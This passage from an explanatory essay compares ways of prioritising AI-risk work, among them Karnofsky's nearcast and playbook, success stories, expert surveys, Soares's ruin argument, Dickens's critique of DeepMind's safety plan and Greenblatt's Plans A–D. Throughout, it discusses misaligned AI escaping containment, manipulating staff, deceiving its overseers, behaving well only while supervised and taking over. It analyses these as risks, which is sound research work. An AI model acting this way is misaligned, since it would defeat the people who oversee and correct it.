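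His nearcast follows a fictional company called Magma, a name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and simplifies a good deal:

- Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year.
- It would do so with existing methods, by having people judge a system's behaviour on many kinds of task and rewarding what they approve of.
- It can spend somewhere between six months and two years on extra safety work before a rival is likely to overtake it.
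- AI has many new commercial uses but hasn't yet transformed the economy, and researchers still can't see much of what goes on inside a model.

*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) derives a list of requirements from this situation. Magma is in the same position as the racers in Karnofsky's minefield, so its main goal should be to make others less likely to cause a catastrophe, without causing one itself. Safe systems could help by fixing the security holes that dangerous ones would exploit, by doing alignment research, or by helping governments detect violations of an agreement. For this work, Magma needs systems that are honest, let people correct them or shut them down, and explain their reasoning. To build them, it needs training methods that don't reward deception, ways to keep systems reliable in unfamiliar situations, and ways to test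 whether any of this has worked.

Security comes up again here, but the earlier item on the list has to be expanded, because Magma now needs to stop the system escaping as well as stop people stealing it. A misaligned AI could use the same security holes as a thief, and it could also manipulate the staff.

Karnofsky didn't expect reality to match this scenario. If transformative AI is a year away and the world has barely changed, the change must be very sudden, and he thought a more gradual transition was more likely. He gave three reasons for using the scenario anyway. First, it is easier to picture than the alternatives. Second, thinking in advance is most useful if transformative AI comes soon, because there will be little time to think then. Third, if people make a new nearcast every few years, they can see how their conclusions change and perhaps learn from it. A recent review of AI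 forecasting, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), makes a related case for including short timelines in government planning. According to the review, experience suggests that preparing for harder scenarios often produces responses that also work well in easier ones.

One reader objected that the word "nearcasting" makes the method sound more credible than it has shown itself to be. Weather and election forecasters can trust their nowcasts because they have a record of predictions that turned out right or wrong, and nobody has such a record for transformative AI. The objection seems fair, and a follow-up by two other researchers illustrates it. They used Karnofsky's scenario to estimate the chance that Magma avoids an existential catastrophe, and one said 25 percent while the other said 56 percent. They differed even more about how much effort matters.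 The first thought that doubling the work on reducing risk would change the risk by about 3 percent of its level, and the second thought 0.4 percent. Two people can evidently agree on a detailed story and still disagree about whether the items on the resulting list are worth much.

The nearcast also doesn't put its items in order. In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky added an international agency that works alongside Magma, but left open how either should choose between its main activities, because the choice depends too much on the details.

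### A spreadsheet of possible outcomes

Open Philanthropy also tried to consider many possibilities at once and put numbers on them. A team led by Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith built a single rough spreadsheet, which Karnofsky called an "integrated model". It contained estimates of how likely each country was to gain a decisive lead in AI, how much various interventions would change that likelihood, and how likely different outcomes were if a given country took the lead.

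Karnofsky wrote that the result was hard to follow and probably brittle, in that small modelling choices might make a big difference. If Open Philanthropy were relying on it for high-stakes decisions, he wrote, people would be right to mock it. The team instead used it to try many combinations of assumptions, looking for conclusions that stayed much the same throughout and for assumptions that mattered enough to deserve more research.

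An example with invented numbers shows what brittle means. Suppose country A has a 60 percent chance of taking the lead and country B has 40 percent, and the chance of a good outcome is 50 percent if A leads and 45 percent if B leads. The overall chance of a good outcome is then (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.45) = 0.48, or 48 percent. A subsidy that raises A's chance of taking the lead to 70 percent would increase this to 48.5 percent if that were its only effect. But the subsidy might also speed up AI and leave everyone less time to prepare. If that lowers the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point whoever leads, the overall chance falls to 47.5 percent, and the subsidy does harm.

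Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories and AI research. A year later, in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote that recent analyses had nudged him into weakly expecting such policies to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind back.

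### Six stories that end well

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and four co-authors looked for what recurs across stories of success. They wrote six short stories in which the arrival of transformative AI goes well, and listed "catalysts" for each, meaning factors that might plausibly make the story more likely.

| Story | What goes right | Catalysts |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | AI systems understand human values and don't naturally seek influence | Fast technical progress |
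| Many safeguards work together | Companies and regulators use so many tests and alarms that no AI evades them all | Benchmarks, fire alarms, auditing firms, red teams, contingency plans, norms, bounties, security clearances, whistleblower protection, transparency rules |
| Accident and regulation | An AI crashes the stock market, and governments clamp down | Lobbying, publicity, field-building, auditing firms, red teams, benchmarks |
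| Alignment by chance | The first transformative AI happens to do what its operators intend, and they use it to align later ones | International treaties, domestic laws, favouring safer kinds of AI |
| The US and China cooperate | Great powers restrict advanced AI until joint research has made it safe | International treaties, control of computing power, diplomacy |
| An Apollo project for AI | One state gets so far ahead that it can afford to be careful and bargain with the rest | Diplomacy, security clearances, red teams, domestic laws |

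(A red team is a group that tries to make a system fail before anyone else does. A fire alarm here is a warning that goes off when an AI crosses a threshold fixed in advance.)

The table contains 19 different catalysts. Red teams appear in three of the six stories, more than any other catalyst. Benchmarks, auditing firms, security clearances, international treaties, domestic laws and diplomacy each appear in two, and the other 12 each appear in one. A funder would be hasty to conclude from these counts that red teams are the best investment.

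The ranking is unreliable because the table's rows don't fully match the stories. Only the story about many safeguards mentions red teams. Governments pass strict new rules in the accident story, but its row doesn't include domestic laws. The US and China set up exhaustive auditing in their story, but its row doesn't include auditing firms. Adding these two entries would bring laws and auditing level with red teams. Information security, the item that stood out in Karnofsky's exercise, appears in no row, even though Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss it elsewhere and think it plausible that somebody will try to steal a powerful model. They describe 24 catalysts and leave six of them out of the table.

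Even a careful count gives every story equal weight. A catalyst's importance depends on the chance that each story's situation arises, multiplied by how much the catalyst would then improve the odds, and added up over all the stories. For example, if red teams improve the odds by 10 percentage points in each of three situations that have a 5 percent chance of arising, the total is 3 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.015. If control of computing power improves the odds just as much in one situation that has a 30 percent chance, the total is 0.03, twice as much even though it appears in a third as many stories. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it unlikely that alignment would turn out easy or succeed by chance. They found the accident more likely than either easy alignment or the many safeguards, though still somewhat unlikely. Their table doesn't reflect these judgements.

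Another difficulty is that all six stories end well. Red teams might be just as common in stories that end badly. Finding out whether they make a difference would require pairs of stories that differ in little else, and an explanation of why one story in each pair ends badly.

The stories also have the same five authors, so they provide much less evidence than six independent stories would. They will all repeat the authors' shared assumptions and omit anything none of the five thought of. One reader pointed out that the story about easy alignment doesn't address whose goals the AI serves or what happens if bad people build it first. The authors accepted this as a fair criticism and said that covering every problem would have made the piece much longer. Another reader suggested a story in which a single actor takes some decisive step before AI reaches human level, which would have added a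 seventh row and changed the count. The authors replied that they had considered including one but feared it would give the effective altruism community a bad name.

Readers also doubted some of the links between events in the stories. One argued that after an AI disaster, other governments might simply be angry with the country responsible and fix the particular weakness. New rules might restrict how companies use AI in finance, for example, without stopping anyone from building ever larger models. Another reader asked how stable the happy endings were. The authors said they could imagine nothing realistic that felt more stable than nuclear weapons do today, which they didn't find reassuring. Their stories therefore seem to end at temporary stopping points, and a list that stops there leaves out whatever keeps the peace afterwards. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay that calls such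 stories "theories of victory", recommends that they be sustainable as well as plausible and useful for deciding what to do. It also notes that there is much less of this work than work on threats.

The count helps identify catalysts worth a closer look. If a catalyst helps in several quite different stories, a funder can support it without betting on one of them. A catalyst that appears once or never may just have been overlooked when the stories were written.

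Emergency planners have long used a more disciplined version of this method. American officials used 15 national planning scenarios to derive a list of capabilities the country should have, and in 2026 the British government assessed 23 capabilities for responding to emergencies. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes doing the same for AI, with detailed scenarios that deliberately cover very different threats. The same capabilities might rank highest whichever strategy a government used to choose between them. If so, the government could act before its officials agreed on which scenarios were likely or how much risk to accept. Although someone would still have to write the scenarios, this would largely solve the problem of how to weight them.

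### Asking more people

Surveys can make a list less dependent on a few authors. In October and November 2022 the think tank Rethink Priorities, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, wrote to 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 replied. Its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. In global health, developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines would be an intermediate goal. Respondents also described the overall plan they would propose for humanity, suggested further goals, and estimated the risk from AI and the date of its arrival.

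The public announcement doesn't report how far they agreed. The results were put in a shared folder with rules about passing them on. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) first gave access on request, then opened the folder to anyone with the link in July 2023. Someone who had worked on the survey later commented on the Rethink Priorities post that ChatGPT and other events had since changed the field so much that readers might notice "odd omissions".

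The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, did publish levels of agreement for a similar exercise. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that companies might adopt. According to their summary, a majority agreed with each practice except one. This is encouraging for anyone who wants companies to adopt them all, but it gives little help to someone who has to choose only three.

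A later paper, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), did try to rank its items, which were 105 areas of technical research. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate the areas they knew about, 53 did. They gave each area up to five points for importance, meaning how much solving its core problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and up to five for tractability, meaning how much progress $10 million would buy in two years. *Expert Survey* multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. Research on how new abilities emerge as AI systems grow came first with 21.25, followed by tests for dangerous knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

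The ranking could easily change, because each area received only about five ratings. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it full marks. If one had given it 3 instead of 5, its score would have dropped to about 18.4 and it would have fallen out of the top five. Many of the people invited had written the key publications in the areas they were asked about, and they may well think highly of their own field. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as only a rough indication.

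Respondents rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable at $10 million, and several of these were about protecting AI systems and the hardware they run on. Karnofsky had similarly concluded from his hypothetical situations that security was both extremely important and extremely difficult. Because the two methods are quite different, their agreement is some evidence for this view. But multiplying importance by tractability pushes such items down the ranking, so a funder who read only the top of the list would miss them.

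Two surveys from 2026 asked about problems more than goals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. The other survey polled people about to attend a meeting of leaders in work on existential risk. Of the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, the 59 slightly favoured putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared an outlook and given them memos that argued for prioritising the risk of people seizing power. One of the organisers replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. If the critic is right, the 59 answers have the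 same weakness as the six stories, since people who have read the same things don't provide independent evidence.

Another critic has argued that surveys are the wrong tool for finding intermediate goals. Surveys can show people what others think, the critic says, but discovering a valuable new goal requires reasoning carefully back from an outcome such as "don't die to AI", then trying hard to find flaws in the result. Rethink Priorities did invite respondents to suggest their own goals, but the 53 on the form came from its own researchers, and all 107 people could judge only those.

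## Whether every item must succeed: Karnofsky's playbook and the case for a plan

A survey respondent can rate 53 goals without deciding whether the world has to reach all of them or only a few. A plan is conjunctive if all of its conditions must hold, like the three at the top of Ana's tree, and disjunctive if any one of several is enough, like her two ways of renewing the passport. In his 2023 playbook, Karnofsky treats the problem of misaligned AI as largely disjunctive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think survival depends on a long list of things all going right.

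### A playbook instead of a plan

People sometimes asked Karnofsky what the plan was for avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he replied that he didn't really think in terms of a plan. Starting a company requires one, because doing nothing will certainly not produce a company and there are several identifiable things to get done. Karnofsky didn't think AI risk was like that, relying on his argument in *Success without dignity* that catastrophe is not the near-certain default, though he added that this was no reason to relax.

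He therefore proposed a set of "plays", each of which might improve the odds. His favourites had to pass a test with two parts. Some success with a play should help a little and a lot of success should help a lot, and the play should help even if people badly neglect the others. In the terms used for goal trees, each play is a contribution, whereas the items in a plan are requirements. People can try several plays and do more of whatever works, and Karnofsky thought most of them could reasonably choose by personal fit. (He learned after drafting the essay that others had been drawing the same distinction, with the same word, in private documents.)

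### The four plays

A small success in alignment research might be enough if the first roughly human-level AIs happen to be easy to align. Karnofsky saw some hope in training them with very accurate feedback, so that they have few chances to score well by deceiving or overpowering the people who judge them. Modest progress on methods such as having AIs debate each other could make the feedback much more accurate. A large success would be a cheap technique that still works on systems far beyond human ability, so that aligned AIs come to heavily outnumber misaligned ones. He thought this was unlikely soon.

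The main objection is that AI might become overwhelmingly powerful before anyone has an aligned human-level system to help with the harder problem. Karnofsky found this plausible but had seen no reason to put its probability above 50 percent. Tom Davidson's analysis implied that far more capable AI could follow human-level AI by only months, but Karnofsky thought human-level systems could do a lot of work in that time. He also thought it mattered whether growth came mostly from running more AIs or from making each one more capable, because many human-level AIs arriving suddenly seemed easier to align than a sudden superintelligence.

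Standards and monitoring could start with voluntary rules that have many loopholes. Karnofsky imagined a rule for any AI that seems able to copy itself and survive without its developers' help. A company that follows the rule could not deploy such a system, or build a much larger one, without strong assurances that it is secure and aligned. If several leading companies signed up, the rest would look odd and have more trouble attracting staff and customers. Even a rule that companies could game would make it harder to release a system they can't show to be safe.

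In the large version of this play, the voluntary rules create a profession of auditors and test designers. When governments decide to regulate, they hire these people and copy their methods. The United States then enforces the rules on other countries, using anything from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare or something more drastic. Even if alignment research achieved little, companies might find that more limited AI could compete.

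Critics object that standards slow careful companies and let careless ones overtake them. Karnofsky called this a serious risk, but replied that careless companies might struggle to get the best staff and customers, which would slow them too or push them to adopt standards.

He also printed a comment by the researcher Carl Shulman that quantifies the difficulty. If developers' effective computing power grows fourfold each year, someone with a sixteenth of the leaders' resources can create the same danger two years later, because 4² = 16. Rules that held violators to about a thousandth of the leaders' resources would therefore delay the danger by only five years. Shulman contrasted this with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Campaigners cut the use of both by more than half, and the countries that kept using them did not end up producing all the world's food or hosting all its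 electricity-intensive industry. Shulman still thought a delay of 3, 6 or 12 months was worth having, since researchers might get alignment to work in the meantime.

The most controversial play is to help a careful AI company succeed. A company that is moderately competitive and much more concerned about alignment than its rivals can earn money for safety work and develop practices that others copy. It can also give people who worry about alignment the experience to become influential elsewhere. It doesn't have to speed up the race much if it never releases anything more advanced than its rivals have. A large success would be a lead of several months, which the company could use to have its AIs do alignment research. If that proved impossible, the AIs could still help produce very strong demonstrations of the danger.

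An AI company can also do almost unlimited harm, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether its leaders will cause it. Until AI is dangerous enough to threaten everyone, those leaders can nearly always argue that they must move fast today to matter later. Karnofsky knew of no failsafe solution to this problem, but thought the prevailing opinion about which companies were better was informative and not wildly wrong. Some people say that anyone who helps an AI company is part of the problem. Karnofsky replied that most of those pushing AI forward don't believe in existential risk or don't care about it, so they would continue even if others stayed out.

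Karnofsky opened this part of the playbook by disclosing his wife's interests in Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that these might affect his views, though he didn't think it safe to assume anything specific about how. He added in a note that he and his wife would still be married if he disagreed sharply with Anthropic's strategy. The disclosure matters more for this play than for the others because the argument depends heavily on a judgement about whom to trust.

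The last play is information security, which also stood out in his earlier exercise with imagined situations. Karnofsky thought a handful of very good people could make a large difference, and could probably make stealing a finished system difficult and unreliable even for a government. He replied to those who think protection is hopeless that making each attempted theft take months helps a great deal. A thief might also need much of the surrounding software and working methods to get the full benefit of a stolen system.

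Karnofsky could not describe a large success for security to match the others. His closest example was an environment secure enough to contain even misaligned AIs significantly more capable than people, which he called somewhat far-fetched. So security fails part of his own test. As in the imagined situations, it mostly protects other measures, so it is more like a requirement of the other plays than a separate play. The careful company's lead, for instance, depends on security, so that play doesn't quite pass the test either.

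Plays can also interfere with each other. If standards slow down careful companies more than careless ones, the second play undermines the third. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a broader conflict, in which fear of some disasters leads people to restrict access to the most advanced models, while fear of concentrated power leads them to spread access widely. The essay suggests that neither extreme is likely to end well. If a funder backs both kinds of measure, some of the grants may offset each other.

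### The case that ruin is the default

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the premise of the playbook. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if superhuman AI is built, people will by default lose control of it (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). Lawfare quotes their central claim that if anybody anywhere builds artificial superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

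Soares, posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, had already described the structure of the argument. People kept telling him that he seemed to expect humanity to thread a needle in order to hit the narrow target of catastrophe. He meant the opposite. Most possible futures end in ruin, he argued, and survival is the narrow target. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI at more than 90 percent within our lifetimes, not counting deliberate misuse. His list of what has to go right has three parts:

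- **The state of the world.** There must be some way to use an early AGI that stops anyone else from destroying the world. A leading organisation must know of it, accept it and have enough time to carry it out. It will probably have enough time only if no one else can build AGI for several years, or if everyone who can is cautious and friendly. Governments must not flail around in ways that prevent the rescue.
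- **The technical work.** Alignment researchers must have a central role in how the AGI is built. They must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work without an actual AGI to study.
- **The organisation that gets there.** Its managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under immense pressure. Its staff must notice warning signs, and must not leak the technology or split up and take it elsewhere.

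Soares acknowledged that some of these trade off against each other. For example, a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation. He also described the list as a toy model of what he believed.

One reader pointed out that the list omits the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, replied that human scientific ability is an accidental by-product of evolution and should be easy to surpass. Bensinger gave the example of the board game Go, in which only about a year passed between a program's first win against a human professional and a professional's last win against the best program. Go is a limited comparison, though, because a Go program doesn't need factories, allies or electricity that its opponent controls, as a rogue AI might.

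How much each measure helps depends on whether one success is enough or all are needed. Suppose four measures each have an independent 20 percent chance of succeeding. If any one is enough, the chance of a good outcome is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent, and doubling one measure's chance raises this to about 69 percent. If all four must succeed, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent, and the same improvement raises it to only 0.32 percent. Anyone who thinks all must succeed has good reason to want a plan that covers everything, or to avoid the problem by not building the technology.

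### The trouble with multiplying many stages

A long enough list of conditions can make almost anything look impossible, and Yudkowsky himself has warned about this. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50 percent chance, or about 2 percent for all six. After Trump passed the first four, the same reasoning gave him a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74 percent.

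Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, identified three common errors in such estimates. People forget that the probability of each stage should assume success in all the earlier ones. A candidate who has won four stages is evidently stronger than anybody thought, and should get better odds in the fifth. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can push the answer towards zero by listing more stages.

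Some readers disliked the word "fallacy" because it lets people dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct if the probabilities are right. One reader quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who said its best forecasters used the method all the time.

*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* applies the warning to the pessimists' argument in an invented dialogue. The pessimist argues that AIs may seem aligned while they are weak enough for people to correct, and still kill everyone once they are stronger. If two dozen things change between those two situations, developers won't get them all right on the first try. The doubter replies by imagining a claim whose correct probability is 90 percent, split into 24 parts. Someone who gives each part a 95 percent chance and treats them as independent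 will conclude that the claim is only about 29 percent likely (0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29). To reach 90 percent, they would have to give each part a chance of about 99.6 percent, which sounds wildly overconfident.

The doubter adds that one could have "proved" in this way that no program would ever make pictures people enjoy, because it would have to get hands, birds and combinations of colours right. Such programs exist because these were never separate problems. The pessimist in the dialogue calls the question stupid and doesn't answer it.

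Soares did answer a version of it. He agreed that his conditions were correlated, because they all depend on humanity's general competence. If people can solve one problem, they can probably solve others. But he thought the evidence on that competence was discouraging. During the Covid pandemic, he noted, the American government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He did not expect an AI disaster to prompt an adequate response when a pandemic had failed to.

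An invented example shows how much the correlation matters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that humanity proves competent. If it does, each of eight conditions has a 95 percent chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 30 percent chance. The average chance for a single condition is 36.5 percent, and multiplying eight of those gives about 0.03 percent. The correct figure is (0.1 × 0.95⁸) + (0.9 × 0.3⁸), or about 6.6 percent, which is about 200 times higher but still below the 10 percent chance that humanity is competent. Listing further problems would lower this figure only slowly, so the argument depends on whether 10 percent is the right number.

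*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which small overestimates add up when someone lists many ways for a thing to happen. If a disaster can happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a 5 percent chance, its probability is 50 percent. A writer who puts each at 8 percent will get 80 percent. In practice, people seldom add up the probabilities. They just call the case "disjunctive" and leave readers to overestimate it. Optimists could make the same mistake with a playbook, because a long enough list of plays makes success look almost certain.

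### Eight conditions behind DeepMind's approach

Michael Dickens applied this kind of analysis to a real document. In April 2025 Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, described how Google DeepMind hoped to prevent severe harm from AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, called it the best plan he knew of from a leading AI company. He then listed eight conditions that it depends on:

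1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, with no unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once stronger abilities emerge, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
3. Somebody can accurately determine what level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous abilities if a system has them.
5. Developers can align the AI that they use for alignment research, or can easily spot it if they fail, or don't need it to be aligned.
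6. Google uses enough of its computing power for alignment research, even if something else would be more profitable.
7. An AI useful enough to solve alignment doesn't itself threaten humanity's survival.
8. An AI short of superintelligence can, in principle, solve alignment.

Dickens didn't attach numbers, but thought some conditions likely and others questionable. If each of the eight had a 90 percent chance of holding and they were independent, all eight would hold with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. Without independence, the probability could be anywhere from 20 to 90 percent. It would be 90 percent if the conditions always held or failed together, and 20 percent if no two ever failed at once, because the eight 10 percent chances of failure would then add up to 80 percent.

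The list fits the DeepMind document imperfectly. The last four conditions concern using AI to do alignment research, and Shah and colleagues write that their approach can be adapted to produce an AI that does this but is not primarily aimed at it. If only the first four conditions were needed, all four would hold about 66 percent of the time. But they also consider it plausible that AI will speed up its own development, and in that case they expect to hand over more of the safety work to AI. The last four conditions therefore matter most when the second is at risk of failing, so they belong to one branch of the plan.

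The first condition needs a similar correction. Shah and colleagues assume that AI's abilities won't jump suddenly when computing power and research effort increase gradually. They explicitly don't assume any limit on how much progress can happen in a month. Extremely fast but smooth progress would satisfy their assumption while leaving people almost no time to react.

The document also doesn't claim to be a complete plan for the world. It leaves new risks from superintelligence to future work, and it describes technical solutions as only half of the picture and governance as the other half. If one of the eight conditions failed, somebody else's efforts might still prevent a catastrophe. Dickens wrote most of the article soon after the document appeared and finished it about a year later, and he says he isn't sure where companies' plans now stand.

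### Adding more routes

Dickens recommends what he calls breadth-first plans, in which the planner takes one action that depends on condition A, another that works if A is false but needs B, and a third that works if both are false but needs C. The fifth condition on his list already has this form, because any one of its three alternatives is enough. If each alternative independently has a 50 percent chance of being true, the condition holds with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent.

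The benefit mostly disappears if the alternatives share an assumption. Suppose all three routes fail unless some assumption is true, and it has a 60 percent chance of being true. If each route still works half the time overall, it must work 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83 percent, of the time when the assumption is true. The chance that at least one of the three works is then 1 − 0.17³, or about 99.5 percent, if the assumption is true, but the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.995, or about 60 percent. Adding more routes that depend on the assumption couldn't raise it above 60 percent, but adding one that doesn't could.

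Karnofsky's playbook appears to rest on a shared assumption of this sort: that safe AIs will stay at roughly human level long enough, perhaps for months, to do much of the remaining work. The large successes of the careful company and of standards both rely on such AIs, and the very secure environment in his far-fetched case might too. An inexpensive alignment technique that worked on any system would not need them, but he also expects automated researchers to do much of the alignment work. If AI passes through the human level in a few days, most of the playbook would be weakened at the same time.

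A reader of Dickens's article raised an extreme version of this problem, asking what breadth-first plan could exist if a 16-hour training run were enough to make an AI vastly superhuman without any warning signs. The reader thought this scenario was, fortunately, at odds with what is known about how AI improves with scale. Halting development would be one route that doesn't depend on a gradual transition, but it would require a great deal of political agreement.

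The broadest published plan Dickens found is in a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which describes four scenarios for the world and what success would require in each. They favour building the ability to shut down AI development everywhere, then using it. Dickens thinks this strategy depends on the fewest conditions, but he adds in a note that the joint probability of the conditions matters more than their number. Two conditions with a 50 percent chance each give 25 percent, while eight at 90 percent give about 43 percent. A global halt might well involve a few conditions that are each very hard to meet.

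He also thinks that the first few branches matter most, and that a plan with alternatives at every level soon becomes unmanageable. He mainly asks companies to publish what they would do if a step in their preferred plan failed. He wants governments to require companies to have a plan for each of a list of scenarios, such as different speeds of AI progress. The DeepMind approach includes some backup, since it tries to train an aligned model and also to limit the harm a misaligned one could do. If the first defence works 70 percent of the time, and the second works in 70 percent of the remaining cases, the two together work 91 percent of the time. They do worse if whatever defeats the first also tends to defeat the second, as a model that is good at deception might.

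### Lists that change with the circumstances

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorts four plans by how much political will there is to carry them out, and describes a fifth case in which almost nobody tries.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety | What people do with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, in strong cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and develop AI slowly |
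| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety while the lead lasts |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2 to 9 months | Use the lead for work on misalignment, then hand over quickly to AIs |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of the computing power | Get what safety research they can from the AIs |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Try to increase political will |

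Which of these plans a person can follow depends mostly on what other people are willing to do, and each plan has its own requirements. Plan A requires inspections that stop countries from cheating. Those inspections are no use to the small team in Plan D, which needs a sympathetic manager and some computing time.

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent in case E, but he thinks efforts should mainly go into Plans C and D rather than Plan A. Some invented probabilities illustrate the reasoning. If there is a 5 percent chance that the world ends up in Plan A, perfecting that plan can lower the total risk by at most 0.05 × 7, or 0.35 percentage points. If there is a 50 percent chance of ending up in Plan D, preparations that cut its risk by 4 percentage points would lower the total by 2.

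Moving the world from E to A would help far more, but the difference between 7 and 75 percent probably exaggerates the plan's effect. A world in which rival governments can cooperate for ten years is likely to be competent in other ways too, as Soares's argument about correlation suggests.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) develops Plan A as a detailed story. The group offers it as a recommendation, whereas its earlier *AI 2027* was a forecast. Tremlett (2026), in a discussion thread also called *AI 2040*, lists six named authors, including Greenblatt. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal forbids sudden leaps driven by automated AI research and requires the most advanced development centres to publish their methods.

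The scenario's supplement, the alignment roadmap, covers a less fortunate world. One of the authors explained in a discussion of *AI 2040* that the roadmap takes the perspective of Plan C and assumes much less lead time than Plan A. It assumes a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead. The company first prepares, then uses its AIs to speed up safety work as they become more useful. When they are capable enough to take over that work, the company pauses and uses most of its remaining lead to make them trustworthy before handing over to them.

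The roadmap also describes when to depart from this sequence. A company with an unusually large lead can pause earlier. If its rivals progress mainly by stealing its work, it loses little by slowing down, because they slow down too. A company might continue past the usual stopping point if it were aiming for a different way out, such as emulating human brains. The roadmap describes itself as a very rough draft and warns that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome of following it.

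A list with branches like these works better under uncertainty than a single sequence, but it adds the requirement that people know which branch they are on. The company in Karnofsky's three-month dilemma couldn't have known whether its lead was one month or twelve, and the roadmap gives different advice for each.

Commenters on *AI 2040* pointed out that Plan A also depends on researchers not discovering a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. One argued that controlling large data centres won't prevent extinction if they do, and wanted penalties for sharing new ideas about AI. An author replied that the plan already includes significant attempts to slow such discoveries, and that he was open to something stricter if there were enough political will. Another commenter warned that if American and Chinese officials oversaw each other's research, both governments could learn of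 such a discovery and each could secretly use it. *AI 2040* includes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which its authors consider a serious proposal and possibly a better one.

### Evidence about the default

Many people hold views between Karnofsky's and Soares's. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, thinks loss of control is more likely than not if companies and countries keep racing, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It would help to know what could change any of their minds.

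Good behaviour from today's AIs does little to change either side's view, because optimists expect it and pessimists also expect AIs to seem aligned for as long as people can still correct them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this lack of a test their main complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Peter Barnett whose report Dickens praised. All three have an interest in the matter, since critics say their own work will destroy the world.) The complaint has some force, because on the pessimists' account the decisive observation would come too late to be useful. But each side has also named things that people could observe earlier.

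According to Soares, his whole argument could fail only if humanity rapidly becomes much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. If governments agreed on strict rules and enforced them before a disaster, that would be evidence of such a change. It would be evidence against it if they made rules only after a disaster and addressed only its immediate cause.

Karnofsky described how researchers might train the misbehaviour out of a system until it seemed extremely well behaved, then look inside and find that it was checking every situation for a chance to misbehave in secret. He wanted such a demonstration because it would persuade people to adopt standards. It would also support the pessimists, because it would suggest that good behaviour under supervision reveals less than he hopes. Finding nothing would be informative only if the same methods could reliably catch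 examples that researchers had planted.

A commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* proposed looking at how developers deal with smaller problems. If a team keeps fixing problems only after they appear, it isn't foreseeing them, which is a bad sign if one will eventually be fatal. There is some reason for hope if the team repeatedly prevents problems instead.

Suppose an optimist expects developers to foresee 60 percent of problems and a pessimist expects 20 percent. Each problem foreseen then triples the odds that the optimist is right, and each one missed doubles the odds that the pessimist is. Someone who starts 90 percent sure that the pessimist is right would be only 25 percent sure after developers had foreseen three independent problems. Pessimists could still object that problems in weak systems are unlike those in strong ones, so the record would be most persuasive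 if it covered problems that appeared only as systems became more capable. Outsiders could keep this record if developers published their predictions before training each new system.

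## How detailed the items are

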